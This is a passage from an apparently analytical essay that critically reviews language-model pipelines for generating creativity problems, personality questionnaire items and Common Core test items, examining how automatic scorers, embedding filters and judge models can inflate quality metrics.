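The researchers also worried about length, because their scorer tends to give longer answers higher marks and the models wrote much longer answers than people do. In the last round, the correlation between length and originality was between -.3 and .3 for most models, so they concluded that length was not the only cause of the rise.

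That conclusion is fair, but length could still have caused a good part of the rise. A correlation within the last round doesn't show why last-round answers scored higher than first-round answers. With a correlation of .3, answers that were two standard deviations longer than before would be expected to score .6 of a standard deviation higher. Comparing the average length of answers in the two rounds would show how much of the rise to expect from length. Length is also only a rough measure of elaboration, since the models tended to pack several solutions into one answer, while people often gave a short solution.

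### The blind review

To find out whether the items themselves had improved, the researchers recruited five people with experience of rating creativity studies. These raters and two of the authors scored scenarios from the first and last rounds on two scales. Complexity was the number of demands in the scenario, meaning obstacles, shortages and anything else a solution could use. Difficulty was how much meeting one demand would make another harder to meet. Both scales ran from 1 (too little) to 5 (too much), with 3 as the ideal. The raters saw only the text of each scenario and did not know which round it came from.

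Many more of the last-round scenarios had the ideal complexity, but difficulty hardly changed. The raters' agreement (the intraclass correlation of their average ratings) was .52 for complexity and .49 for difficulty, so only about half of the variation in those averages reflected real differences between scenarios. Such disagreement can hide a difference between rounds but is unlikely to create one, so the improvement in complexity is believable, and a small improvement in difficulty might have gone unnoticed.

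The ratings played no part in the loop, so this review was a held-out check, and it supports the claim that the items improved in one respect. It doesn't show that selecting for originality caused the improvement, because the paper gives the ratings by round and not by selection method. Several rounds of imitating any reasonable examples might also have produced richer scenarios. A comparison with last-round scenarios from the random runs would help test that explanation.

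Laverghetta and colleagues print two scenarios that the middle-sized Llama wrote from the same word list. In the first-round version, Noah is a 25-year-old who works as a gardener for a company. A new customer, Lily, keeps asking him for extra work, and he feels overwhelmed but doesn't want to lose his job. He is thinking of talking to his manager but worries that this could backfire.

In the version from the last round, Noah is 35 and looks after plants in a community garden with his wife Lily, a painter, and their young son James. A new family, the Smiths, has been stealing the plants and selling them at the farmers' market. Noah and Lily don't want to confront the Smiths. They are thinking of asking James's teacher for help, but she is a close friend of the Smiths, and involving her might make trouble for James at school.

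The researchers consider the second version better because the problem is clear and the characters' relationships create competing demands, though they note that some details seem irrelevant. It replaces "extra work" for a customer, which is hardly a problem for a gardener, with the real problem of a thief whose best friend teaches your son.

But the scenario also grew from about 140 words to about 230, and it steers people more heavily towards a particular solution. The rule about phrases was meant to remove scenarios that do this, but both versions passed because "considering" is not one of the seven phrases. The first version suggests its solution in one sentence, by mentioning the manager, and the second uses four sentences to suggest the teacher. The metric does not discourage this, and the extra people in the scenario may have given the answering model more to write about.

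### What the originality score measures

Even if the items improved, a higher score is evidence of a better creativity test only if the scorer can recognise original answers. On problems it had not seen in training, its scores correlated .41 with human ratings, accounting for about 17% of the variation in those ratings. *Automatic Scoring of Metaphor Creativity with Large Language Models* reports a correlation of .68 on unfamiliar prompts for a similar RoBERTa scorer. CPIG averages the scores of 10 to 20 answers per item, which removes much of the random error but not any error the answers share.

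The scorer had also learned from people's answers, and CPIG applies it to answers by language models. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) tested other scorers in this situation in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*. They used the alternate uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for a common object. Psychology students and ChatGPT-4o produced 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, about three quarters of them from ChatGPT. Two trained raters scored every answer without knowing its source. ChatGPT-4o and two specialised scorers trained on human ratings, OCSAI and CLAUS, also scored every answer.

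OCSAI's scores correlated .59 with the human ratings for people's answers alone, but .28 over the whole collection. The researchers then split the students into a more creative and a less creative half, and cut every answer down to its core idea to see whether the scorers were responding to elaboration. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Rater | ChatGPT, full answer | More creative students, full answer | ChatGPT, core idea | More creative students, core idea |
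|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.99 | 2.11 | – | – |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.06 | 2.78 |

The human raters ranked the more creative students first, while all three programs ranked ChatGPT first. When the programs scored only the core ideas, they ranked these students above ChatGPT, though for OCSAI the difference was too small to be sure of. The students had an advantage because each rater's own scores determined who belonged to the more creative half. But they had the same advantage when the programs scored the full answers and still ranked ChatGPT first.

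The result might not apply to CPIG, which used a different task and scorer. Domanti and colleagues also did not ask people to rate the core ideas, so elaboration might also sway human raters. Still, the study makes it quite likely that some of the rise in CPIG's scores came from more elaborate answers. Reducing the first- and last-round answers to their core ideas and rescoring them would test this with little extra work.

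### Why a higher average need not separate people

The weakest inference is from the average originality of the answers to the item's power to reveal who is creative. Average originality corresponds to the difficulty of a reading item, measured by the share of pupils who get it right. CPIG therefore selects for the easiest items, those on which respondents do best, but a test-maker mainly needs items that separate more creative respondents from less creative ones.

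A simple model makes the difference clear. Let C be a person's creativity, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the people taking the test. The originality of that person's answer to an item is

Y = m + aC + e

where m is the item's average, a is how much originality increases with creativity on that item, and e is luck, with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between originality and creativity is then

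a / √(a² + s²)

The average, m, no longer appears in the formula. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 on two problems. On the first, the average answer scores 2.0 and a is 0.5, so someone one standard deviation above the mean in creativity can expect 2.5 and someone equally far below can expect 1.5. On the second, the average is 3.0 but a is only 0.2, so the same two people can expect 3.2 and 2.8. Scores on the first problem correlate .71 with creativity, and scores on the second correlate .37. CPIG would keep the second, but a developer would need 63 problems like it to measure creativity as accurately as ten like the first.

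A scenario full of odd characters and objects, for example, could prompt almost anyone to write something unusual, because the text already contains the material for an unusual answer. It would be an excellent prompt for a brainstorming session. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that carefully designed items could make language models more creative, and maximising average originality is sensible for that purpose.

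They also argue for using it in a test, on the grounds that a creativity test is only as good as its ability to draw out original responses. A problem can't distinguish between students if none of them can think of an original answer. The human raters in the shoe-and-fork study gave 94% of the answers a 2, and a task that helped the more creative students stand out would have been more informative. Raising a very low average may improve discrimination, provided that the better answers rise more than the rest.

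At the top of the scale, the effect goes the other way. Scores between 1 and 5 with an average of m can have a standard deviation of at most √((m − 1)(5 − m)), which is 2 at an average of 3, about 1.3 at 4.5, and zero at 5. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human evaluators found stories by people and by language models largely indistinguishable in quality, but a judge model gave every model-written story a perfect mark for originality. Several different models had written those stories, so the marks contained no information about which model wrote more original ones.

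### Could the loop aim at discrimination instead?

A developer could try to estimate discrimination from simulated answers and select items on that estimate, but CPIG would first need a fixed group of simulated people who answer every problem. It draws profiles at random for each item, so nobody can check whether those who do well on one problem also do well on the others. It would also need more than 10 to 20 answers, because with so few, chance correlations would be even larger than those of the 30 coin-tossing pupils.

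More answers would not necessarily help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested 42 language models on 793 multiple-choice reading items from Cambridge English tests, with discrimination figures from real students. Among items at the same level of English, the models' direct predictions of discrimination had almost no relation to the real figures. The median rank correlation was .01, and the best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached .17.

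They then had the models answer the questions and calculated discrimination from the answers, as if each combination were a test-taker. The rank correlation with the real figures was .23, which was better but still too weak for calibrating items. Most of this came from differences between models. Prompts that told a model to act as a weaker or stronger test-taker did not reliably make it perform worse or better. Each CPIG run uses a single model for all the answers and changes only the profile, so it lacks the more useful variation between models.

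Multiple-choice reading is very different from creative problem-solving, and profiles based on personality questionnaires may work better than just an instruction to be a weak student. In the Cambridge data, harder items also tended to discriminate less, with a correlation of −.37, so an item's average score was some guide to its discrimination. But part of that relationship reflects differences between the levels of the examinations, and a correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in discrimination unexplained.

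Selecting items is much easier with answers from people, even when a program scores them. Roger Beaty, one of CPIG's developers, had earlier helped select prompts for the alternate uses task. *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task* (Beaty, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) started with 46 objects and answers from 175 people, who each gave one creative use for each of 23 objects. A program scored originality by semantic distance, or how far apart the object and its proposed use are in meaning. The researchers kept 13 objects on which the same people tended to score well, including a brick, a candle and a sock.

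Selecting items that agree with one another has its own dangers, as the arithmetic of internal consistency showed. Beaty and colleagues therefore compared the resulting scores with human ratings of creativity and a measure of creative personality. The scores were moderately related to both, and the results held up in a new group of people. The procedure would not have favored an object that made everyone's answers equally strange.

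### Originality and the rest of creativity

A creativity test could measure originality perfectly and still miss part of its construct, because psychologists usually say that a creative solution must also be effective. For example, Noah and Lily could deal with the Smiths by filling the community garden with plastic plants, which is original but leaves them without a garden. Laverghetta and colleagues acknowledge that originality is only one criterion and propose optimising for several at once, perhaps with separate judge models that rate the items and suggest improvements.

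More judges would help only if they measured different things. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025) asked language models to rate ideas for originality and three of its facets (uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness). Giving the models example ratings improved their accuracy, but it also raised the correlations between the facets and originality to as high as .99. At that level, four scores per idea give a developer little more information than one. Models might separate effectiveness from originality more easily than they separated these facets, but a developer would have to check.

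### "Valid and reliable"

Laverghetta and colleagues write in their abstract that they found "strong empirical evidence that CPIG generates valid and reliable items", and in their introduction that these items are as valid and reliable as the ones people write. They are much more careful in their conclusion, where they point out that nobody yet knows how well the items would work with human participants and advise against using them before a more extensive review.

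The paper's conclusion is the better guide to its findings. The paper defines reliability as giving consistent results over repeated measurements, but it reports only how well raters of the scenarios agreed, not how consistent test-takers' scores were. It also reports no ratings of expert-written problems, which it would need to claim that its problems equal those of human writers. Its evidence for validity is the rise in originality scores, the checks on length and duplicates, and the better complexity ratings. In Messick's terms, the ratings are evidence about content. A trial would be needed to show that the scores correlate with other measures of creativity, or that people solve these problems by thinking creatively.

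Two of CPIG's developers have since helped run a large trial of generated creativity problems, though for a different task. In *Automating creativity assessment in engineering design*, Luchini, Beaty and colleagues (2026) had a language model write design problems on topics such as traffic in very large cities and access to clean water. Forty engineers first reviewed the content, and 43% of the generated problems passed, compared with 20% of the expert-written ones. The researchers then gave problems to 462 engineering students, and 65 experts rated the solutions.

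The scores for originality, effectiveness and number of ideas all had excellent reliability, between .92 and .95. Originality and effectiveness correlated .73, so in this task the students with original ideas mostly had workable ones too, and measuring only originality would still have captured much of the difference in effectiveness. The trial shows that language models can write creativity problems that work well with people. However, it compared generated problems with expert-written ones, while evaluating CPIG requires comparing problems from before and after selection for originality.

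## Personality items filtered by the structure of their embeddings

AI-GENIE, a method for writing personality questionnaires, selects items without using any answers, whereas CPIG could score its problems only after language models had answered them. A personality item is a short statement, such as "I keep my work organized", that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A developer who wants fifteen statements about conscientiousness normally plans several kinds, such as some about tidiness and some about keeping promises. AI-GENIE uses embeddings to check whether the items fall into the planned groups based on their wording alone, and deletes items that don't fit clearly into one group.

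Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino (2026), in *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE*, tested the method on the Big Five personality traits and gave each trait four attributes, such as friendly, positive, assertive and energetic for extraversion. They wanted to spare experts from reading most of the generated items. In an earlier project that they describe, four psychologists went through thousands of items written by GPT-2, a very old model, and kept fewer than a hundred.

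### How AI-GENIE deletes items

The writing model receives the four attributes, a few sample items and a request for two new items per attribute. The program repeats the request until it has at least 60 items for the trait. Each new request lists the items so far and tells the model not to repeat or rephrase them. AI-GENIE puts no scores in the prompt, whereas CPIG showed the model high-scoring items to imitate.

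An embedding model then turns each item into a list of 1,536 numbers. The remaining steps use statistical methods that psychologists designed for people's answers. In ordinary questionnaire data, each row is a person and each column is an item, and two items correlate if people who agree with one tend to agree with the other. In AI-GENIE's table, the columns are still items, but each row is one of the 1,536 positions in the embedding. Two items correlate if their numbers rise and fall together, which tends to happen when the items have similar meanings.

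The program builds a network from these correlations, with items as points and lines between related items. A network with a line between every pair would be too dense to be useful, so the program keeps only some of the lines, using one of two methods. The triangulated maximally filtered graph, or TMFG, adds items one at a time and keeps a small number of strong connections. The graphical lasso keeps a line only where two items are still related after allowing for all the others. The Walktrap algorithm then takes short random walks along the lines. These walks tend to stay within clusters of closely connected items, which the algorithm identifies as communities. Psychometricians call the whole procedure exploratory graph analysis.

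The first round of deletions removes redundant items, which guards against ending up with ten copies of the best item. Two items are redundant if they have nearly the same connections to the rest of the network. For example, "I enjoy social events with lots of people" and "I thrive in ..." might be redundant. The program keeps whichever item overlaps less with the others, and repeats this until no redundant pairs remain. The usual threshold for overlap, .25, let through items with almost identical wording, so Russell-Lasalandra and her coauthors lowered it to .20 by trial and error.

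The second round removes unstable items. As Russell-Lasalandra, Golino and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Ultimate Tutorial for AI-driven Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, the program generates 100 slightly different versions of the embeddings, drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the original, and finds the communities in each. It deletes any item that appears in its usual community in fewer than 75 of the versions, and repeats the process until every remaining item is stable. One deleted item was "I make myself known at parties", which the model had written as an assertive item but which was sometimes grouped with the friendly ones.

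To be kept, an item must differ enough from every other item to pass the first round and resemble its neighbours enough to pass the second. The 100 versions differ only by random noise, so if the embedding model consistently misrepresents an item's meaning, the error will appear in all of them.

### Scoring the match

Since the prompt asks for items by attribute, every item comes with an intended group. AI-GENIE measures its success by comparing the intended groups with the communities, using normalised mutual information, or NMI:

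NMI = 2I / (H₁ + H₂)

H₁ is the entropy of the intended groups, the uncertainty about which group a randomly chosen item belongs to. H₂ is the same quantity for the communities. The mutual information, I, is how much knowing an item's place in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its place in the other. NMI is 1 if the two groupings are identical and 0 if neither gives any information about the other.

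Suppose a pool has three organised items and three disciplined items. The program puts all three organised items and one disciplined item in one community, and the other two disciplined items in a second. H₁ is then 1 bit, H₂ is .92 and I is .46, so NMI is .48. If the program then deletes the misplaced disciplined item as unstable, the remaining communities match the plan perfectly and NMI rises to 1, even though the five remaining items haven't changed.

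With few items and many groups, even random groupings share some information. Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. This makes comparisons between pools fairer, but it doesn't fix the problem in the example, because the five remaining items also have an AMI of 1.

Most of AI-GENIE's deletions depend on redundancy and stability, and only indirectly on NMI. But after removing redundant items, the program tries both the full embeddings and a sparse version in which most of the numbers are zero, and continues with whichever gives the higher NMI. Because the procedure partly selects for NMI, the final NMI can't serve as a held-out check on it.

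### What the filter and the prompt achieved

Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues had five language models, all now old, write items at three temperatures, which set how randomly a model chooses words. They generated 100 pools for every combination of model, temperature and trait, nearly half a million items in all. Filtering raised the average NMI in every condition. The average gains for the fifteen combinations of model and temperature ranged from 8.7 to 20.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Results with AMI were similar for most of these combinations.

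The worst set of items improved the most after filtering. Llama 3 at its highest temperature rose from 51.2 to 71.2, while GPT-4o at its lowest temperature rose from 83.6 to 94.5. A developer who chose a model by how much the filter improved its items would pick the one whose items still scored lower after filtering.

The filter could also remove a large share of the items. In a worked example, GPT-4o wrote 320 items, 64 for each trait, and the filter kept 181. Extraversion scored a perfect 100, but with only 27 of its 64 items left.

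Better prompts can reduce the need for deletion. In *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026) tested six prompts on four models, GPT-4o and three newer ones. Under the most basic prompt, the redundancy step removed an average of 35.9 items from GPT-5.1's pools of about 60. Under the fullest prompt, which included the list of earlier items, it removed 2.3. The fullest prompt left 56 or 57 items after both rounds of deletion, with an average NMI of about 98, while the basic prompt left 16 to 29 items.

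The fullest prompt also told the model to act as an expert psychometrician and gave it sample items. Without the list, those two additions did little, so the list almost certainly caused the improvement. But for GPT-4o at the highest temperature, the fullest prompt lowered the final NMI from 94.3 to 85.8.

GPT-5.1's result is the best evidence in the loop's favour. Its NMI was already above 91 for the whole pool, before any deletions, so removing awkward items can't have inflated it. The score shows that GPT-5.1 wrote varied items that mostly kept to their attributes, at least as the embedding model represents them. The study had no human raters or respondents.

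### Evidence from people's answers

The original AI-GENIE study did include people. Each of the five older models wrote a new Big Five questionnaire, and filtering left between 28 and 35 items in each. About 1,000 American adults completed each questionnaire, 4,964 people in total. In three questionnaires, exploratory graph analysis of the answers grouped the items into exactly the five intended traits. In Mixtral's, it placed one item with the wrong trait. In Llama 3's, it placed two openness items with neuroticism, which also made the other openness items unstable.

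The filtered items did well in this held-out check. At the level of broad traits, grouping items by the meaning of their text evidently predicts well how people's answers will group. But broad traits are easier to separate than narrow attributes, which the analysis of people's answers didn't test. For example, telling an item about worrying from one about keeping a tidy desk is much simpler than telling organised from disciplined. Nobody answered the deleted items either, so the unfiltered questionnaires might have produced the same five groups, and the trial doesn't show that the filter improved the items.

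The redundancy filter also missed some repetition. The method's own test found three to five redundancies in the answers to every questionnaire, although the embeddings had shown none above the threshold.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), an independent team, have since used AI-GENIE as the first stage of a longer project, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They wanted to measure how far people trust a particular piece of medical advice from an AI system. GPT-4.1 wrote 60 items on trust and distrust. Filtering left 28, and NMI rose from 90.6 to 100.

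Ten experts then rated how relevant and representative each of the 28 items was. Kopka and colleagues dropped eight items that fell below the usual standard of approval from at least eight of the ten experts. They also dropped the ten items that only just met it, because they wanted near-unanimous approval for the scale as a whole. In total, they dropped 18 of the 28 items that had achieved a perfect match, and they report that some of these were irrelevant or didn't fit the theory.

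A trial with 385 people in the United Kingdom tested the ten remaining items. Participants read about a patient's symptoms, decided what care to seek, received AI-generated advice and decided again. Among the 146 whose first decision differed from the advice, scores on the new scale correlated .35 with switching to the advice, compared with .24 for an established scale of trust in automated systems. The margins of error overlap, but the new scale predicted switching at least as well as the old one.

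The scale is also narrow. Its five trust items correlate about .75 with one another on average. They include "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" and "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", which people are bound to answer in much the same way. Correlations this high raise internal consistency, but they mean that additional items add little to prediction. Kopka and colleagues consider the limited breadth acceptable for a short scale about a single piece of advice.

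### A better match with fewer attributes

Filtering can raise the match while removing part of what the developer planned to measure. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (Brooks, 2026) measured how often this happens by following 32,000 Big Five items through AI-GENIE's procedure. Two mid-sized open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, wrote the items in 400 pools. Each pool covered one trait and had 80 items, 20 for each of the trait's four attributes. Brooks then filtered every pool with each of five embedding models under both network methods, and all but one of the 4,000 runs finished.

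Because each trait had four attributes, a perfect result would have exactly four communities. The share of runs with exactly four rose from 32.93% before filtering to 73.02% after. The average AMI rose for every combination of embedding model and network method (see table), although AMI fell in 276 individual runs.

| Embedding model | Items left of 80, TMFG | AMI before and after, TMFG | Items left of 80, graphical lasso | AMI before and after, graphical lasso |
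|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 38 | .58 to .87 | 60 | .69 to .84 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 45 | .66 to .90 | 64 | .77 to .89 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 44 | .65 to .90 | 62 | .76 to .88 |
| Qwen 4B | 49 | .69 to .91 | 64 | .78 to .89 |
| Qwen 8B | 51 | .72 to .90 | 63 | .79 to .89 |

Under TMFG, the five embedding models differed greatly before filtering and were almost the same afterwards. BGE-M3 started with the poorest match and nearly caught up, but discarded more than half of the items to do so. Brooks then counted empty cells, which are attributes that had lost all 20 of their items. BGE-M3 left 119 of 1,596 cells empty (7.5%), while Qwen 8B left 27 of 1,600 (1.7%). The graphical lasso deleted fewer items and emptied between 0.2% and 1.3% of cells, depending on the embedding model.

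The number of communities wasn't a reliable sign of success either. With Qwen 4B and TMFG, 311 of the 400 pools ended with exactly four communities, but only 106 of those matched the four attributes perfectly. In six of the 311, every item for one attribute had been removed, and the remaining items for the other three had split into four communities.

Losing an attribute can produce a perfect score. Suppose a pool has 24 conscientiousness items, six each for organised, responsible, disciplined and prudent. The items for the first three attributes form clear communities, but the prudent items split evenly among those three communities. An item about reading a contract before signing it might join the organised items because both concern paperwork. One about sleeping on a big purchase might join the disciplined items, and one about asking who will be affected by a decision might join the responsible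 ones. NMI for this pool is .66. If the prudent items are unstable and the program deletes all six, NMI rises to 1.00.

The score is perfect because the calculation includes only the items that remain, so it compares three intended groups with three communities. The questionnaire now severely underrepresents the construct. Someone who keeps a tidy desk and pays every bill on time but gambles their savings would score as highly conscientious.

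Brooks found that conscientiousness lost whole attributes more often than any other trait. It also had the lowest average NMI in the original AI-GENIE study, both before and after filtering. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues mention an item about double-checking work before submitting it, which belonged to the disciplined attribute but might sit closer to the responsible items. Many readers would call double-checking prudent. The filter has more items to delete when a trait's attributes overlap this much.

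An attribute can also narrow without disappearing. Removing "I make myself known at parties" may have been sensible, since the item is a little ambiguous. But if every item about being assertive among friends drifts towards the friendly group and is removed, the remaining assertive items will be about situations such as chairing meetings. The scale would then measure how assertive people are at work. Brooks's count of empty cells would not detect this change, because assertiveness would still have items, and neither would AI-GENIE's score.

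Perfect separation may be the wrong goal for personality traits. Psychologists group friendliness and assertiveness under extraversion because the same people tend to have both. If this grouping is right, some good items will lie between the two, and a filter that deletes them will make friendliness and assertiveness look more distinct than they are.

### Different embeddings, different questionnaires

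Brooks also checked whether the same items survived under different embedding models. For each pair of models, the overlap is the number of items that both kept, divided by the number that at least one kept. It ranged from 41% to 56.5% under TMFG and from about 67% to 75.5% under the graphical lasso, which keeps more items.

Based on the average number of items each embedding model kept, random deletion would give an overlap of about 46% for the pair that reached 56.5%, and about 34% for the pair that reached 41%. The observed overlap is therefore only a little higher than chance would produce. If the filter were detecting a property of the items themselves, such as clarity, the models should keep much more similar sets of items.

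The disagreement is surprising because the embedding models broadly agree about which items are similar. When Brooks ranked all 3,160 pairs of items in each pool by similarity, the models' rankings correlated between .73 and .87. But whether an item passes the filter depends on small differences near a threshold. One item about acknowledging another person's superior skill was closest to "humble" for the three Qwen embedding models and closest to "compassionate" for the other two.

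The prompt used to write the items also made a difference. Half of the pools came from a prompt modelled on AI-GENIE's, which named the attributes and let the model use those names in the items. The other half came from a prompt that banned those words and described typical behaviour instead. Among the items Qwen wrote for the anxious attribute, filtering with Qwen 8B kept 46.3 percentage points more than filtering with BGE-M3 under the first prompt, but only 0.8 points more under the second. Brooks picked out this contrast after seeing the results, so it may be an extreme case.

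Some of the dependence may come from using embeddings in place of people. The statistical methods require a sample size, and the program uses the embedding's length, as if each number were a respondent. The sample size is therefore 1,024 for BGE-M3 and 4,096 for Qwen 8B, which changes how strictly the graphical lasso prunes the network. Length can't be the whole explanation, because BGE-M3 and Qwen 0.6B have embeddings of the same length but had the lowest overlap of any pair under TMFG.

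In a second study, Brooks assembled the surviving items into candidate forms for experts to review. Each form had 40 main items, two for each of the 20 attributes, and 40 alternates. A program ranked the surviving items by how much closer they were to the definition and typical behaviours of their own attribute than to those of any other attribute of the same trait. Forms built from the same items with different embedding models shared a median of only 6 of their 40 main items.

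There were about 330 eligible items for each attribute, so two forms chosen at random would probably share fewer than one item. Sharing six suggests substantial agreement about which items are typical. The embedding model also affected the forms twice, first through the filter and then through the ranking. Still, changing the embedding model, which most developers would regard as a technical detail, would change 34 of the statements that a panel of experts sees.

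The rule for combining the two network methods mattered less. One version of the form accepted items that survived under either method, and another accepted only items that survived under both. The stricter rule removed 35% of the eligible items, but the two versions still shared a median of 29 of their 40 items. Items on the stricter forms did not do consistently better on Brooks's other checks, such as those that flag double questions or strongly evaluative wording.

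### A filter before expert review

AI-GENIE's developers, Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues, don't claim that it can validate a questionnaire by itself. They use "validation" only for evidence about internal structure, one of Messick's six aspects of validity, and write that content still needs expert judgement and that links with other measures need new data from people. Within these limits, the filter is useful because it costs almost nothing, gives the same result every time for the same items and embeddings, and works equally well on items written by people. Kopka's team cut 60 items to 28 before asking ten experts for ratings, and ended up with a useful scale.

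Expert review is much better at removing bad items than at noticing missing ones. If ten experts each rate 28 statements for relevance, they will find the irrelevant statements, but a high average rating doesn't show whether the filter has already removed an attribute. Reviewers need the original plan and the number of items left for each part of it. Brooks also recommends showing them items that narrowly missed selection and recording why each item was removed.

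Coverage quotas are a more direct remedy. In Brooks's second study, every form that could be built had two main items and two alternates for each of the 20 attributes, under both rules for combining the methods. The quotas worked because each form drew on 20 pools per trait, so an attribute that vanished from one pool was still available in others. A developer with a single pool of 80 items would have no items left for that attribute. The developer could then ask the writing model for more, or set a minimum number of items per attribute that the filter must keep. None of AI-GENIE's six steps includes such a minimum.

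A quota guarantees only that each attribute has some items. The assertiveness items could still end up covering only behaviour in meetings unless the plan listed friends and family as separate settings.

Stronger writing models may also lose fewer items to the filter. GPT-5.1 kept nearly all of its items when it was given the ones it had already written, while the smaller models in Brooks's study were given their recent items and still lost between a fifth and a half on average. The two studies used different embedding models, which may explain part of the difference.

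The study shows that the choice of embedding model changes which statements reach reviewers, and that the match can rise as attributes disappear. Brooks had no data from respondents and no expert ratings of the items, so the study can't show whether the deleted items were good or which of two forms would measure personality better. Forms that share only 6 of 40 items might still rank people in nearly the same order, in which case the choice of embedding model would matter much less than the overlap suggests. A researcher could test this by giving the same people two such forms and a sample of the deleted items, then checking whether the forms agree and whether the deleted items predict anything that the surviving ones miss.

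## School test items revised until an AI judge accepts them

A school test item must meet more conditions than a personality statement. Its answer key must be right, its wrong options must be clearly wrong, and it must suit the grade and match something in the curriculum. Embeddings can't check most of this, so some developers use a judge model instead. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes CLAIM, a very large project of this kind. CLAIM writes English items for the Common Core, a set of standards for what American pupils should learn in each grade.

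CLAIM produces multiple-choice items with one correct option, multiple-select items with several, and fill-in items in which pupils write the missing word. The answer key for a fill-in item has to list every acceptable answer. Most of the difficulties were with fill-in items.

### Draft, attack, verdict

Each request to CLAIM specifies a grade, a standard, a format and a difficulty. A language model restates the standard, lists three or four likely misunderstandings, plans the item, writes it and goes through a checklist. In a multiple-choice item, each wrong option must match a particular misunderstanding, and the options must be similar in length so pupils can't pick the longest. For a fill-in item, the model writes a complete passage, blanks out the most important word and rewords any synonym or definition of it that is still visible.

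A second prompt in the same conversation then tells the model to act as a hostile reviewer. The model can still see its draft and, with some providers, its earlier reasoning. For fill-in items the prompt lists five attacks:

- Put every answer from the key into the blank and delete any that don't fit.
- Think of three to five other answers an expert might give, and add those that fit.
- Check whether the words just before the blank give the answer away, as in "badge of ___".
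- Check whether the passage already contains the answer.
- Check the facts in the explanation that accompanies the key.

These instructions are much more specific than a request to look for mistakes, which probably helps. But the same model writes and reviews the items, so it may well miss errors that come from its own misconceptions.

A commercial model judges the revised item against more than 100 criteria. The weakest area limits the overall score, so good writing shouldn't make up for a wrong answer key. An item passes if it scores above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is not one of the ten models that wrote items.

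### Two uses for the judge's comments

CLAIM feeds the judge's verdicts back into later prompts in two ways. The first is through examples. By the main run, CLAIM had collected 23,530 accepted items and 2,992 rejected ones, and each prompt included three of each. The rejected items came with the judge's score and reasons, and the writing model had to name the fault it would avoid.

The second is a store of 44,844 rules that a program extracted from the judge's comments. Each rule describes a problem and its correction. One describes an explanation that gave the capital letter B "one round part" instead of two. The program files the rules by standard and format, and adds ten relevant ones to each prompt. Only 3,556 items failed during the whole project, so most of the rules must come from comments on items that passed.

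Chen and colleagues also kept a much shorter list of general instructions for each format. About 12 were enough for multiple-choice and multiple-select items. The list for fill-in items grew from about 15 to 42 over several rounds, as the developers responded to failures.

The loop therefore gives the writing model a lot of information about what the judge scores highly. The model gets high-scoring examples, as in CPIG, along with low-scoring ones, the reasons for their scores and thousands of corrections. All of this comes from the same judge that passes or rejects the next item.

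### The metric rose

In the main run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 items covering all 755 standards, and 97.8% of them passed. The pass rate was 99.1% for multiple choice, 98.4% for multiple select and 96.5% for fill-in, and at least 95.3% for every combination of grade and format. Items labelled easy passed at almost the same rate as items labelled hard, but this only means that the judge found the labels about equally suitable. Field testing would be needed to show whether pupils find the hard items harder.

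The loop seems to have helped weaker models more. For Kimi K2.5, the share of Grade 12 fill-in items that passed rose from 68.6% to 88.5% in a week as the rules accumulated. But some of Kimi's items came from an older method without hostile review. Over the whole project, 84.2% of Kimi's fill-in items passed with the review and 77.9% without it. If the earlier batch used the older method, the review could account for several points of the rise. Chen and colleagues never removed one component at a time, so the contribution of the mined rules is unknown.

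A pass rate of 97.8% is very high by the standards of professional test development. *Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) studied 52,759 English and mathematics items from a large American state testing programme, which had permanently rejected 34% of them, including 30% of the English items. Rejections before any pupil had tried the item made up 14% of the total. Some of the reasons were unrelated to quality, such as corrupted data or the lack of a suitable exam. CLAIM's items may be better, but I think it is more likely that its judge is less strict.

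Maeda and Lu also trained a model to predict rejection from an item's text. Given one rejected and one accepted English item, it would rate the rejected one as more likely to be rejected 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's input didn't include the reading passages, which probably made prediction harder. But it was trained on tens of thousands of real decisions, so the result suggests that an item's wording often doesn't reveal what is wrong with it.

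### Where more rules stopped helping

Chen and colleagues tracked Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on Grade 12 fill-in items through four rounds of changes to the instructions. The rate went from 89% to 92.7%, fell to 91%, then rose to 93.2%, about five points below the same model's rate for multiple choice. The fall came after they added ten instructions at once, which they suggest interfered with one another. It might also be noise, because the pass rate changed by about as much (1.8 points on average) when the judge scored the same batch twice.

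Changing the writing model had a larger effect. With the same mature instructions, 96.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's Grade 12 fill-in items passed, compared with 90.2% of Gemini's.

The researchers also read the failing items from each round, 10 to 12 at a time, and counted two kinds of mistake in the answer keys. A key can include a wrong answer or omit a right one. After they added instructions to be stricter about what to accept, wrong inclusions fell from 8 to 3 and omissions rose from 2 to 4. They interpret this as a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake.

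The trade-off is plausible, but the counts are very small. If the instructions had no effect on the mix of mistakes, a shift at least this large towards omissions would happen by chance about one time in seven. The total number of mistakes also fell from 10 to 7, which would be an improvement if a larger sample showed the same drop.

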